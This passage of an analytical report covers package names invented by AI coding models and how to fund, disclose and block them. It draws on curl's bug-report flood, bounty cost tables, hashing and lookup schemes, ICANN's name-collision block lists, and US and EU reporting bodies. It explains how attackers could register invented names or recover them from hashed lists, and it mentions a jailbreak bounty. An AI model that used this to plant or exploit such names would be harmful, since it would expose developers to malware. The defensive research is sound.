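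Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked an AI model to find a flaw and sent in whatever it wrote. Stenberg required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN. Banning people didn't work because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

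The number of reports then fell substantially, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But the project had also changed the site where it accepted reports, so the end of rewards may not fully explain the fall. In March it returned to its old platform, HackerOne, still without rewards.

The reports came back even though no money was on offer. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared, and 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, as high a share as before AI tools became common. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) calls the reports typically accurate but too wordy.

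Accuracy didn't reduce the team's work. At a 15–16% confirmation rate, the team has to assess more than six reports for each real vulnerability. If each report took one person-day, the team would spend more than six person-days per vulnerability before writing a security notice. Stenberg (2026) says in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take more time to assess.

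Duplicate reports had also become routine because, according to the slides, several people were running the same tools. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, one of medium severity and the rest low. The project had asked for the scan, but in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) thinks other people with similar tools would probably have found and reported the same flaws.

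Since 26 October, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, because the team could no longer cope. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. A programme for invented names couldn't safely handle reports in public, because each report would contain everything an attacker needed.

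Larger organisations have had to limit what they accept too. SecurityWeek reported that by August 2026 Google had temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software.

Invented names should be easier to check than flaws in curl, because a program can do much of the checking. For his November recheck, Churilov sent 14,821 requests to the registries and related services over two days and got no server errors. Asking the models for each of his 2,282 names ten more times would cost around $125 at his average price. But somebody still has to decide whether an apparent mistake is correct code, and the recheck ruled out about a third of his original candidates.

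### A price for every name

Churilov's sweep found 2,282 invented names for about $1,160 in model charges, or 51 cents each. A bounty programme paying $100 a name, which is very little for a security bounty, would have paid $228,200 for them.

People registered 25 of those names in about six months. If the programme had prevented all 25 registrations, it would have spent about $9,100 on each. That assumes somebody acts on every report, but a developer that buys a package name can't make PyPI block it. If the registries had blocked only half of the 25 in time, the cost would have doubled to about $18,300 per registration prevented.

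Many registrations aren't attacks, either. Only one of the 25 packages has a malware record, and 22 remain uninspected. For each malicious package it prevented, the programme would have paid from about $9,900 if all 22 are malicious to $228,200 if none are. The higher price could still be worth paying if the one package would have stolen a large company's credentials, but it would be a waste if two people would have installed it.

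The cost per registration would fall by half if people kept registering names at the same rate for another six months. But by then the models may have changed and may no longer be giving anyone the old names.

The bigger problem is that a $100 bounty is nearly 200 times the cost of finding a name. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 of the names, and testing those two models cost about $105. A bounty hunter could have collected $100,500 for those names. Others would see the same profit, run the same public prompts, and submit thousands of duplicates.

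Hunters could also write prompts that encourage mistakes, such as requests for a tool that obviously doesn't exist. The resulting names would be real model output, but few ordinary users would see them. The programme would have to judge whether each prompt was realistic, which is much harder to automate than checking a registry. Without a limit on the number of payments, the programme could also run out of money quickly. At $100 each, the 205,474 names in the 2024 study would have cost $20.5 million.

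Lowering the price to $1 would remove most of the profit, and with it most people's reason to take part. The company would also have to check thousands of reports, each worth less than the time needed to read it.

### Paying for less

A programme could instead pay for a narrower kind of finding. The table compares some options. The prices, the numbers of payments in the third and fourth rows, and the cost of labour in the last row are assumptions.

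| What the company pays for | Price | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invented name in the sweep | $100 | 2,282 | $228,200 |
| Names that all five models invent | $100 | 104 | $10,400 |
| An agent shown trying to install an invented name | $1,000 | 20 | $20,000 |
| A new class of error | $25,000 | 2 | $50,000 |
| One commissioned sweep, with ten days' work at $1,000 a day | $11,160 | 1 | $11,160 |

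Paying only for the 104 names that all five models invent would reduce the bill by 95%. It wouldn't reduce the cost per registration, because people registered just one of those names, and that package was empty. But the 104 names made up 42% of all mentions of invented names in the sweep, so the programme would pay about $3.85 per mention covered instead of $36. Cost per mention is probably the better measure here, since a name that models give more often can reach more users. A careful programme would also leave out the four npm names that only Ember can publish.

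No single company benefits enough to buy the list alone. Four companies made the five models, and if one of them bought the list and had the names blocked, the other three would get the same protection for free. An equal split would cost each company $2,600, which is trivial for all four, so the obstacle is getting them to agree on a common programme.

A programme could pay researchers only when they show that an invented package name leads to an installation. If the rules required installs on strangers' machines, they would encourage people to register invented names and leave the packages up for as long as possible, as an attacker does. A dishonest researcher could also rent a few servers and install the package on them.

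A demonstration on the researcher's own machine would be better. The researcher gives the company's coding agent an ordinary request and records it trying to install a package that doesn't exist. The installation fails, nobody registers the package name, and the company can repeat the test. The demonstration would also show a fault in a product the company controls, which answers the objection that a model's mistake isn't a discrete bug.

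Churilov didn't test agents, so nobody has measured how many of his names would pass this test. Paying $1,000 per demonstration would cost less than paying $100 for every name if fewer than a tenth of the names passed. The company should pay once for each missing check rather than for each name, or researchers would report the same fault hundreds of times under different package names.

A company could also pay once for the discovery of a new class of error. In early 2026, good candidates would have been models naming the wrong owner for a new GitHub repository and models giving the same secret key to many users. One report can lead to a fix that covers many cases. For example, requiring a search before downloading protects against wrong names that nobody has collected yet.

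OpenAI already pays this way for biological risks. Its private programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety questions. The reward, which OpenAI doubled in 2026 from $25,000, is for one general method instead of for each dangerous answer. A class of naming errors is harder to define than success on a fixed set of questions, so researchers and companies would sometimes disagree about whether a finding was new. For example, they might disagree about whether a skill with an invented owner is a different class from a repository with one. A small panel could decide a few such cases a year, which is much less work than judging thousands of names.

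Invented package names themselves would no longer qualify, because Lanyado and others have described them publicly since 2023. That's appropriate, since developers know about the problem and can measure it on their own.

### Commissioned sweeps, grants and retainers

A company can also pay for the search instead of the findings. In the table, a commissioned sweep costs $11,160, or about $4.90 a name, almost all of it for labour. Four sweeps a year would cost $44,640, about a fifth of the price of buying the names from one sweep at $100 each. The ten days of labour are a guess, but Churilov's corrections suggest that most of the effort goes into checking.

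The contract could specify which models to test, how to check the names, and who may see the list. The contractor gets the same fee whether the sweep finds 50 names or 5,000, so it has no reason to pad the list with improbable prompts. The company also learns when a model does well, which a bounty can't show because a lack of reports may only mean that nobody looked.

OpenAI already uses outside firms for other security work. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from the company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences alongside its own staff. The announcement doesn't mention invented names, but a sweep for them would be a small addition to a project like that.

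A *retainer*, a regular fee that keeps a contractor available, suits this work better than a single commission. Each new model needs its own sweep before release, which may come at short notice. The contractor would also have the lists from earlier sweeps and could check whether anyone had since registered the names on them. But a contractor that depends on one developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, so the contract should let the contractor warn registries directly if the developer does nothing.

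Grants are better for comparing rival companies' models, because the researcher can publish results that none of the companies would have commissioned. A grant of a few thousand dollars could have paid a second person to check Churilov's public files, and might have prevented the leak. The money could come from a fund that several developers support, so no single developer controls the results.

Whoever pays for a sweep should also pay for the work it creates. Anthropic scanned curl and suggested patches for many of the 45 findings, but curl's maintainers still had to assess them. PyPI's single full-time safety engineer would be in the same position if five developers each sent a list every month. The sponsors could hire one contractor to merge the lists and remove the errors, and could also pay for the hours PyPI spends on the rest.

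A commissioned sweep's one serious weakness is that the contractor finds only what the contract describes. Eriksen discovered `react-codeshift` without asking a model anything, and Birsan's method was just as unexpected. Developers should keep some bounty money for people like them. But in Eriksen's case, it's hard to say which developer should have paid, because nobody has publicly identified the model that made up the name.

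## Sharing findings without giving attackers a list

When a contractor finishes a sweep, somebody has to decide who may see the resulting list of invented names. That decision depends on what a reader could do with the list that they couldn't already do without it.

### What a published list adds

A published list can give an attacker names they didn't have and show which of the names they already had are most worth registering.

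Churilov's leaked list mostly did the second for an attacker who had already run a sweep. For someone who never had, it did both.

Keeping findings secret harms defenders who can't run a sweep themselves. A volunteer who maintains a free security tool might be able to pay $1,160 for the models but not have the days needed to check the results.

Attackers and programmers mostly need the list at different times, though. An attacker wants package names that nobody has registered. A programmer who tries to install one of those gets an error, with or without the list, and needs the list only once somebody has registered the name and the installation would succeed. Among defenders, only the registries need the unregistered names, so that they can block them.

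### What the researchers released

Spracklen and colleagues promised to publish their prompts and code, but they offer their master list of invented names and the detailed results of their 30 tests only to "verified researchers" on request. The code includes a single script that puts the prompts to any chosen model, finds the invented names and saves them, so anyone with the code can make a new list.

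That was probably the right choice. Churilov says he couldn't have repeated the study without the released material, and an attacker could easily write a similar script. The old list would still have saved an attacker from testing 16 models, and the detailed results would have shown which names came up most.

Churilov offers his models' raw answers on the same terms and otherwise publishes totals. He also shows readers four real mistakes, such as `@opentelemetry/auto`, which are safe to publish because they belong to npm scopes that somebody else controls, so no outsider can register them. All four are JavaScript names because PyPI has no scopes, even though most of the shared names are for Python.

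Neither paper explains who counts as a verified researcher. A professor with a university address will presumably get the list more easily than a volunteer with a security tool, who may have more use for it. Each recipient also makes a leak more likely. If 20 people have the list and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. Churilov leaked his own list after sending it to only two organisations.

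### Tools that publish the names

Some toolmakers publish all their findings. *SlopGuard*, a free tool from 2026, checks the packages a project uses and stops the build if one looks dangerous. It comes with a database of invented names, and its update command downloads a plain file from a public web page, where an attacker can download it too. The database also seems to rank the names, since the tool's sample output gives `react-codeshift`, which Eriksen has registered, a recurrence score of 0.71.

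The scoring system suggests that SlopGuard doesn't need to publish the unregistered names. A package missing from the registry scores 0.85 out of 1, which is enough for the most serious warning. A match in the database scores 0.90. The database therefore matters mainly for packages that exist, because no other single warning sign scores above 0.35. SlopGuard could remove every unregistered name from its public file and still warn everyone except people who use it offline. Somebody would have to keep those names on a private watchlist and add each one to the file as soon as it was registered.

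*slopspotter* checks one Python package at a time. It gives its highest warning only for names that are in its author's database and can be installed from PyPI, which is when a warning is most useful. But its documentation illustrates a lower warning with an invented name described as missing from PyPI, which gives attackers a name they could register.

DepScope's *AI Hallucination Corpus* (2026) is a public-domain list of 162 hallucinated package names from 18 software ecosystems. For some names it gives the package the model probably meant, which helps defenders. It also shows how often each name has come up, which gives attackers a ranking. The counts are small, however. Only seven of the 50 names in the public preview had come up more than once, and the highest count was 25.

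A tool can also detect invented package names without containing a list of them. The open-source language model scanner garak checks a model's output for packages that are missing from a list of real ones. Its default Python list dates from 9 December 2021. Such a list is safe to publish, and an old one has the advantage of excluding packages that attackers registered later. It also excludes legitimate packages published since then, so this method works better for testing a model than for deciding what a programmer may install.

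### Deadlines designed for patches

Coordinated disclosure usually resolves the conflict between secrecy and publication by delaying publication. The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how companies should receive reports and publish warnings, but it sets no universal deadline. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports, normally publishes after 45 days. According to its disclosure guide, coordination gets harder as more companies become involved.

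Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a stricter rule than most. It gives a company 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the company meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline, unless it expects a fix within another 14 days. A flaw fixed in that extra time becomes public no later than day 120. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. The team's researchers had previously let companies choose the timing, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, 95.5% of the flaws reported under the deadline had been fixed in time.

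When a model invents a package name, there is no single fix that could start the 30-day clock. PyPI can block the name in minutes, but the maker of a coding tool may need weeks to add a check, and the model's developer may not change the model's answer until it releases its next model.

Refusals are a bigger problem, because Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw if a company decides not to fix it. Six of the eleven recipients rejected the HalluSquatting report, so a researcher following this rule could have published working addresses as soon as the first refusal arrived. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm, because turning one of its reports into an attack takes substantial extra work and anyone able to do it could find other flaws. It accepts that some attackers wait for flaws that need only a little more work. With an invented package name, the attacker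 only has to register it, so Project Zero's argument doesn't justify publishing names that are still available.

Ninety days is also a long time to wait for a registry to block names. Half of the unpublished names that people registered during Churilov's study were taken within 89 days. Seven days, Project Zero's limit for flaws already under attack, would be a more sensible target for blocking a short list.

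Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow fixes. A researcher with a list of shared names has to report to several recipients, but each one needs only part of the list. Churilov plans to send each developer the results for its own models. Researchers could likewise send PyPI only the Python names and npm only the JavaScript ones.

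### Announcing a report without its contents

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing its reports before publishing details of the flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the recipient, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that a supplier often has a fix before the companies that use its component have passed it on to customers. Because of the early announcement, those companies know to ask about the fix.

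The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The list puts some pressure on Google without showing attackers how to exploit the flaws.

A researcher who finds package names invented by a model could announce how many they sent to each recipient, and later how many PyPI had blocked and which companies had refused to act. This would help because many coding tools run on another company's model, and their makers may never hear about a report to the model's developer. The announcement shouldn't mention the kind of question that produced the names. If it mentioned laboratory equipment, for example, attackers would know what to ask about.

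### Why hashing doesn't hide the names

A *hash function* turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and the only practical way to recover the text from the code is to guess. A researcher might therefore publish hashes of the invented names instead of the names themselves. A programmer's tool could hash each package's name before installing it and check for a match among the published hashes.

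Unfortunately, invented names are easy to guess. Suppose the list includes the hash of `react-codeshift`. An attacker who has seen a model recommend that name can compute the same hash, find it on the list and conclude that the name is worth registering. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 names, including all 104 shared ones. An attacker with those names could hash them in a fraction of a second and pick out the 104, without testing the other three models, which cost Churilov about $1,055.

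An attacker could recover many of the names from the hashed list without using a model. Of the 104 names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. PyPI and npm have about 5.1 million registered names, and each has roughly 600 one-edit variants, which makes about 3 billion guesses. A good graphics card computes billions of hashes a second, so it could find all 54 names in seconds. Without the hashed list, the attacker couldn't tell which of the 3 billion possible names models invent.

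A deliberately slow hash function, like those that protect stored passwords, would stop this kind of guessing. If each guess took one second, 3 billion guesses would take a single processor about 95 years, but the attacker with 1,005 names from a sweep would finish in 17 minutes. Mixing a secret value into each name before hashing wouldn't help, because every tool that checks the list would need the secret, and attackers can download those tools too.

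Researchers can use hashing to prove when they had a list. The researcher adds a long random value to the whole list, publishes a single hash of both, and reveals the list and the random value later. Nobody can guess the list and the random value together, so the hash doesn't reveal what is on the list. This could settle a dispute about who found a name first, or show a bounty programme that a report predates an attack. Churilov published a hash of his analysis plan, but only alongside the results, which was too late to prove when he wrote the plan.

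### Services that answer questions about names

A lookup service keeps the list on its own server and lets programmers check package names against it. If they had to send the names in full, a company might reveal its private package names, which an attacker needs for dependency confusion.

*Prefix lookup* reduces this risk. The programmer's tool hashes the package name and sends only the first few characters of the hash. The service returns every hash on its list that begins with those characters, and the tool checks for a full match itself. For `react-codeshift`, the tool would send `7c`. There are 256 possible two-character prefixes, so each covers about 3,300 of PyPI's packages. The service therefore can't identify the package the programmer is looking up.

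Prefix lookup protects the person asking but not the list. An attacker can request all 256 prefixes, assemble the complete set of hashes, and then guess the names as before.

*Private set intersection* lets two parties compare lists and find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, a company turns each of its package names into a number $h$, raises it to a secret power $a$, and sends $h^a$ to the service. The service raises this to its own secret power $b$ and returns $h^{ab}$. The service also turns each name on its own list into a number $g$ and sends $g^b$, which the company raises to the power $a$ to get $g^{ab}$. Two names match if $h^{ab}=g^{ab}$. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers.

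The service never sees the company's package names, and the company can't test more guesses on its own because it doesn't know $b$. But the company does learn whether each name it submits is on the list, so an attacker posing as a company could submit the 1,005 names and learn which 104 are on it.

So the service has to limit how many names each account can check. Suppose the limit is ten a day. An attacker would need 101 days to check 1,005 names with one account, but only one day with 101 accounts. Whoever published the 1,525 empty PyPI projects in 2025 had created at least 254 accounts by 24 June, enough to check 2,540 names a day. An honest company with 500 packages and one account would need 50 days. The limit would hurt the company more than the attacker unless the service also checked who its customers were.

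It would be better for the service to answer only for packages that already exist, telling the user whether a model had invented the name before anyone registered it. Users would lose nothing, since unregistered names fail to install anyway. Attackers would have to register a name to find out whether it was on the list, and if it was, the service would then warn its users about that package. Anyone who didn't use the service would still be at risk.

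The service could even publish this part of the list. Churilov could print the names that people registered after his sweep, since nobody else can take them while their owners keep them. Others could then inspect the 22 packages he didn't inspect. He would need to describe the names carefully, because some of the owners are probably honest. Unit 42 could also publish the malicious domains it redacted.

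### Blocking names before publishing them

A registry can make the unregistered names safe to publish by blocking them first. If PyPI had blocked the 41 available names on the day Churilov reported them, the leak a day later would have given attackers few or no usable Python names.

Once the names are public, developers can test new models against them, and honest publishers can find out why PyPI refused a name. A developer might train a model to avoid only the published names, so researchers should keep some names private for testing. They should also check other registries before publishing a name, because one that PyPI blocks may be free on npm.

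ICANN did something similar in 2013, before introducing many new domain endings such as `.guru` and `.camera`. CircleID's *Introduction* (2013), by Verisign's chief technology officer, Burt Kaliski, explains the danger. Some organisations used unofficial endings inside their own networks, and their machines sometimes sent requests for those private names to the public internet. The public system had always replied that the name didn't exist. If one of those endings became real, a stranger could register the name and receive the requests. ICANN called this a *name collision*. Invented package names are also dangerous because people request them before anybody owns them.

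ICANN built its block lists from samples of the requests reaching the internet's root servers, which direct traffic for every domain ending. *New gTLD Collision Occurrence Management Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2013) says ICANN used yearly samples from 2006 to 2013 and some additional data from 2010. For each new ending, ICANN listed the names that machines had requested under it, such as `example` in `example.guru`. The company running the ending could open it sooner by agreeing to keep those names switched off. In some cases the company could sell a blocked name, but had to tell the buyer that the name might never work.

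In November 2013, ICANN published the lists as a 54-megabyte download, announced in *Reports for Alternate Path to Delegation Published* (2013). The lists recorded requests for domains that didn't exist, much as 404 logs record requests for missing web pages. Such lists would normally be far too dangerous to release, but blocking the listed domains was supposed to make them safe.

ICANN refused to use this method for 25 endings, including `.web` and `.blog`, because the names machines requested under them changed too much from year to year. PyPI could apply the same test to invented names by sweeping the same model twice, a month apart. If the two sweeps produced mostly different names, a block list would soon be out of date.

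### How ICANN released the names

A permanent block would have kept honest buyers out, so in 2014 ICANN adopted a way to release the names. ICANN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) describes *controlled interruption*, which each new ending had to go through for at least 90 days. During that time, a request for an affected name received the address 127.0.53.53, which points back to the machine that sent the request, so no stranger received any data. The unusual address also appeared in the machine's logs, where an administrator might notice it and fix the problem. The company running the ending could then activate the names, subject to trademark rules.

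Advisers had suggested sending the requests to a server that could explain the mistake to users. ICANN's *Minutes* (2014) record that the committee in charge rejected this because of privacy and legal risks. Defensive packages that report each installation to their owner raise similar but milder concerns.

PyPI could release a blocked name once new sweeps stop producing it and the 404 logs show few requests for it. It shouldn't rely on the sweeps alone, because people may still be using an old model or a copied file that contains the name.

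### What went wrong with the lists

Verisign argued that the lists missed too much. It runs .com, which competes with the new endings, so it had a commercial reason to find fault, but its evidence was good. Kaliski's *DITL Data Isn’t Statistically Valid for This Purpose* (CircleID, 2013) describes a name missing from the list for a recently added ending. Verisign had recorded 918 requests under that name from machines looking for their network settings. A stranger who registered it might have been able to answer them.

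In *The Effectiveness of Block Lists to Prevent Collisions*, Verisign researchers Thomas, Labrou and Simpson (2014) studied failed requests at two of the root servers over five and a half months. They found 27.5 million distinct names, nearly 80% of which appeared on only one day. On an average day, 22.5% of the names were new. Collecting data for longer improved the block lists, but by less and less. They concluded that blocking names from a sample appeared ineffective.

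A sweep is also a sample, so it will miss many names. For ICANN, missing a rare request could matter a great deal, because it could come from a hospital's internal network. Missing a rare invented name matters less, because a package name that a model gives once in six months will seldom harm anyone. The most dangerous invented names are usually those that models give most often, and a sample is likely to catch them.

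The other failure was in enforcement. CircleID's *Uncontrolled Interruption?* (2014) reports that dozens of names on the block lists went live anyway. The companies cancelled nearly all of them over a weekend in February 2014, after outsiders began reporting the mistake. Publishing the list gives attackers targets if the registry doesn't enforce the block, but outsiders could spot the mistake only because the lists were public. A package registry should test that it refuses every name before anyone publishes the list. This is easier for PyPI, which enforces its own blocks, than for ICANN, which relied on many separate companies.

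ICANN's *Name Collision Analysis Project Study Two Report* (2024) found that controlled interruption worked as a warning but sometimes caused severe disruption. It recommended replacing the 2014 rules and keeping long-term records of requests to help detect manipulated data. If PyPI blocked names automatically, it could face manipulated data too. Someone could get a package name that a rival planned to use blocked by sending thousands of requests for it. Long-term records would help PyPI detect this, because a sudden jump in requests from a few machines would look suspicious.

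ICANN now even publishes a ranking. According to notices copied to a domain forum in *Name collision*, a tool launched in early 2026 shows how popular each possible top-level ending is in past requests. Publishing this is fairly safe because ICANN evaluates every application for a new ending, so an attacker can't register the top entry the same day, as they could with a package name.

### Names and secrets that nobody can block

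ICANN could impose its block lists because the new domain endings hadn't opened yet and the companies behind them wanted its approval. But anyone can already buy a domain like those on Unit 42's watchlist within minutes. A researcher who finds one should tell the brand it imitates and keep the name private until the brand has bought it. If the brand declines, the researcher can publish the number of domains but not their names.

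Invented repository addresses are harder to deal with. GitHub could block an unused account name, but some of the addresses in the HalluSquatting study pointed to real people's existing accounts. GitHub can't reasonably stop those people from creating a repository with a particular name, and publishing the address would give attackers a reason to break into the account. Researchers can publish the error rates and send the addresses to GitHub and the makers of the coding agents.

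Nobody can block the secret keys that a model repeats in many users' programs, and publishing one would expose every website that uses it until the owner replaced it. Hashing works better for keys than for package names, provided the key is long and hard to guess. An attacker could match a published hash only by getting the same key from a model, and would then have the key anyway. A website owner who can't run a sweep could hash their own key, check whether the hash is on the list, and replace the key if it is.

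An attacker could still use the hashes to check which of the keys they had collected the researchers had also seen. The developer should therefore warn the users it can identify before anyone publishes the list. The list should leave out short passwords, because an attacker could guess them from their hashes.

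## Who could receive and pass on the reports

The HalluSquatting researchers wrote to eleven companies and projects separately, and two of those referred them to another team. Anyone who finds names that several companies' models invent would similarly have to contact each model's developer, the makers of coding tools that run on those models, and the registries. Sending one report to a body that passed it on would be easier.

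*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a body for AI flaws of every kind, along with a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. The proposed coordination centre would handle flaws that affect several developers, such as a jailbreak that works on one company's model and also on its rivals'. A package name that five models invent is the same sort of problem.

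Cattell and Ghosh (2024) had earlier suggested adapting coordinated disclosure to AI through a "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure" process, in which an adjudicator decides whether a reported problem is valid. They noted that machine learning problems have to meet thresholds of statistical validity, and that many aren't vulnerabilities as security teams use the word. Both points apply here. A model may never repeat one name and may give another every time, so somebody has to decide how often a name must recur for a report to be valid, and the researcher and the developer have opposing interests in where that threshold is set.

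### The standard form

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website where anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw and get a standardized, machine-readable report. The user can then have the site send the report to government agencies, incident databases, model developers, platforms that host models, or the university's own Software Engineering Institute. Recipients can deal with the flaw themselves or coordinate a response among the affected companies.

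Churilov could have described his 104 shared names in one such report instead of writing a new email for each recipient, but he would have had to leave out the names themselves. Some incident databases publish what they receive, and the form makes it easy to add a recipient who shouldn't see the names. The report should give the models, the method and the number of names, and each registry should get its own names separately. The university doesn't list package registries among the recipients, so the researcher might still have to contact PyPI directly.

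### What legal protection would cover

A company protects researchers by promising not to sue them or close their accounts if they follow its published rules. For a researcher running a sweep, losing the account is probably the larger worry. A company is unlikely to sue over tens of thousands of programming questions, but an automated system might well wrongly flag them as abuse, and a researcher who lost an account halfway through would also lose the comparison between models. Making this promise would take a developer almost no money or effort.

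The promise would give much less protection to people who register invented names, because it binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI could promise not to sue somebody like Lanyado, but PyPI could still close his account, and the owner of a computer that had installed his package could still complain. It seems right for legal protection to favour searching and reporting over defensive registration.

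Companies also need protection to compare lists with competitors. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share threat information from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warned in September that the Act would expire at the end of that month. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) still described it as nearing its end, so Congress had apparently extended it briefly. It's also unclear whether a list of names that nobody has attacked yet counts as threat information. Four large developers could easily afford to share a sweep, but their lawyers might reasonably want that question settled first.

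### Four places to send one report

Suppose a researcher finds that models from four companies recommend the same nonexistent package, whose name anyone could register on PyPI. Four existing bodies might accept the report, but none can compel a developer or a registry to act.

| Body | Would it accept the report? | Whom could it tell? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon | Probably, because the problem affects several companies | Any developer or registry it chooses to contact |
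| Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse | Doubtful, because it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software | AI developers, software suppliers and operators of essential services |
| The CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities | Only for a specific product that fails to check names | Everyone |
| OpenSSF's collection of malicious packages | Only once somebody has published malware under the name | Everyone |

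The two public catalogues are useful at different times. A CVE number identifies a flaw in particular versions of a product, so it would suit a coding agent that installs packages without checking them, and users could see which version fixed the problem. It wouldn't suit the invented package name, because the name has no version and the entry would reveal it to attackers. OpenSSF has no package to record until an attack starts, but from that day security tools can read its record and block the package.

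CERT/CC is the best fit of the four. It has long experience with flaws that affect many suppliers at once, and it runs VINCE, an online system where researchers and companies can work on a case together. But its usual threat to publish would be a mistake while the name is still available, and threatening to announce a developer's inaction without giving the name would put less pressure on the developer.

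Choosing the right form has become harder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is moving to a separate system called VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. From 17 November 2026, researchers who want CISA to act have to report there, while CERT/CC continues to accept reports through the old system. Researchers who want help from both may have to file twice.

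### Gold Eagle and the proposed sharing centre

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a coordination group, in July 2026, following an executive order in June. AI models had begun finding software flaws faster than people could fix them, and the government wanted developers and essential services to share their findings without duplicating each other's work. The group includes developers of open models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), though the White House didn't say which ones.

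Gold Eagle has close to the right membership for a report about shared invented names, but it collects mistakes that AI models find in people's code, whereas an invented name is a mistake in the model's own answer. The staff could stretch the definition to include invented names, since an attacker can use either kind of mistake to run malware, but nothing published so far suggests that they have.

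Security specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, saw value in a clearinghouse that checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Churilov's recheck showed that a list of invented names badly needs checking and removal of duplicates.

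Moussouris doubted that CERT/CC, which handles the incoming reports, had enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Participation is voluntary. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the government hadn't explained how companies could take part or how it would keep their submissions confidential. Before sending anything, a researcher with a list of registrable names should want a written explanation of how the government would keep it confidential.

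The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a different body, an information sharing and analysis centre for threats to AI security (*AI-ISAC*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office. In February 2026 a CISA official told reporters that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that existing centres could do this work. That seems sensible for invented names, because a new centre would have to recruit the same companies again and a researcher can't send a report to a body that is still under discussion.

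Industry groups have started projects to coordinate the handling of software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive lists Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Akrites (the Linux Foundation) and Athena (the security company Chainguard). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expects that every flaw will need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". For an invented package name, the flowchart can be short, because the registry can make the name harmless before anyone else acts.

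### Whether EU law requires a report

The European Union has gone further than any of these voluntary schemes. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any *actively exploited vulnerability* in their products. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw in somebody's system without the owner's permission.

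The company must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and an initial assessment within 72 hours, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's reporting platform was running by mid-September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). One submission reaches ENISA and the national response team in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional cases the team that first receives the report can delay passing it on.

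This is the "report once" system that researchers lack, but it doesn't cover names that no attacker has used. A developer could find 1,000 registrable names in a sweep and not have to report any of them to the EU.

After an attack, it is hard to decide whose product was at fault. Suppose a programmer at a German company that makes factory equipment asks Cursor, running an Anthropic model, to write some code. The model makes up a package name, and the agent installs a malicious package listed on PyPI under that name.

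- If the package ends up in the equipment the company sells, the company has to report it. If the malware only reaches the programmer's laptop, the company probably doesn't, unless the attacker could get from there into the products. Brombach explains that problems confined to a development environment matter only if they could compromise the products.
- Cursor is also a product on sale in the EU. Its maker would have to report only if the missing check is a vulnerability in Cursor. The HalluSquatting researchers' correspondence suggests that it would say no.
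- Anthropic supplied the name but not the product that installed it. The Act covers remote services mainly when a product's own manufacturer designed them or had them built, so a model that one company rents from another may fall outside it. OpenAI's position would be weaker if the agent were Codex, because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model.
- PyPI served the file. The Act gives lighter duties to *open-source stewards*, organisations that support free software used in commerce, and the Python Software Foundation may be one. But stewards report only to the extent that they help develop the affected product, and an invented name isn't a flaw in Python or pip.

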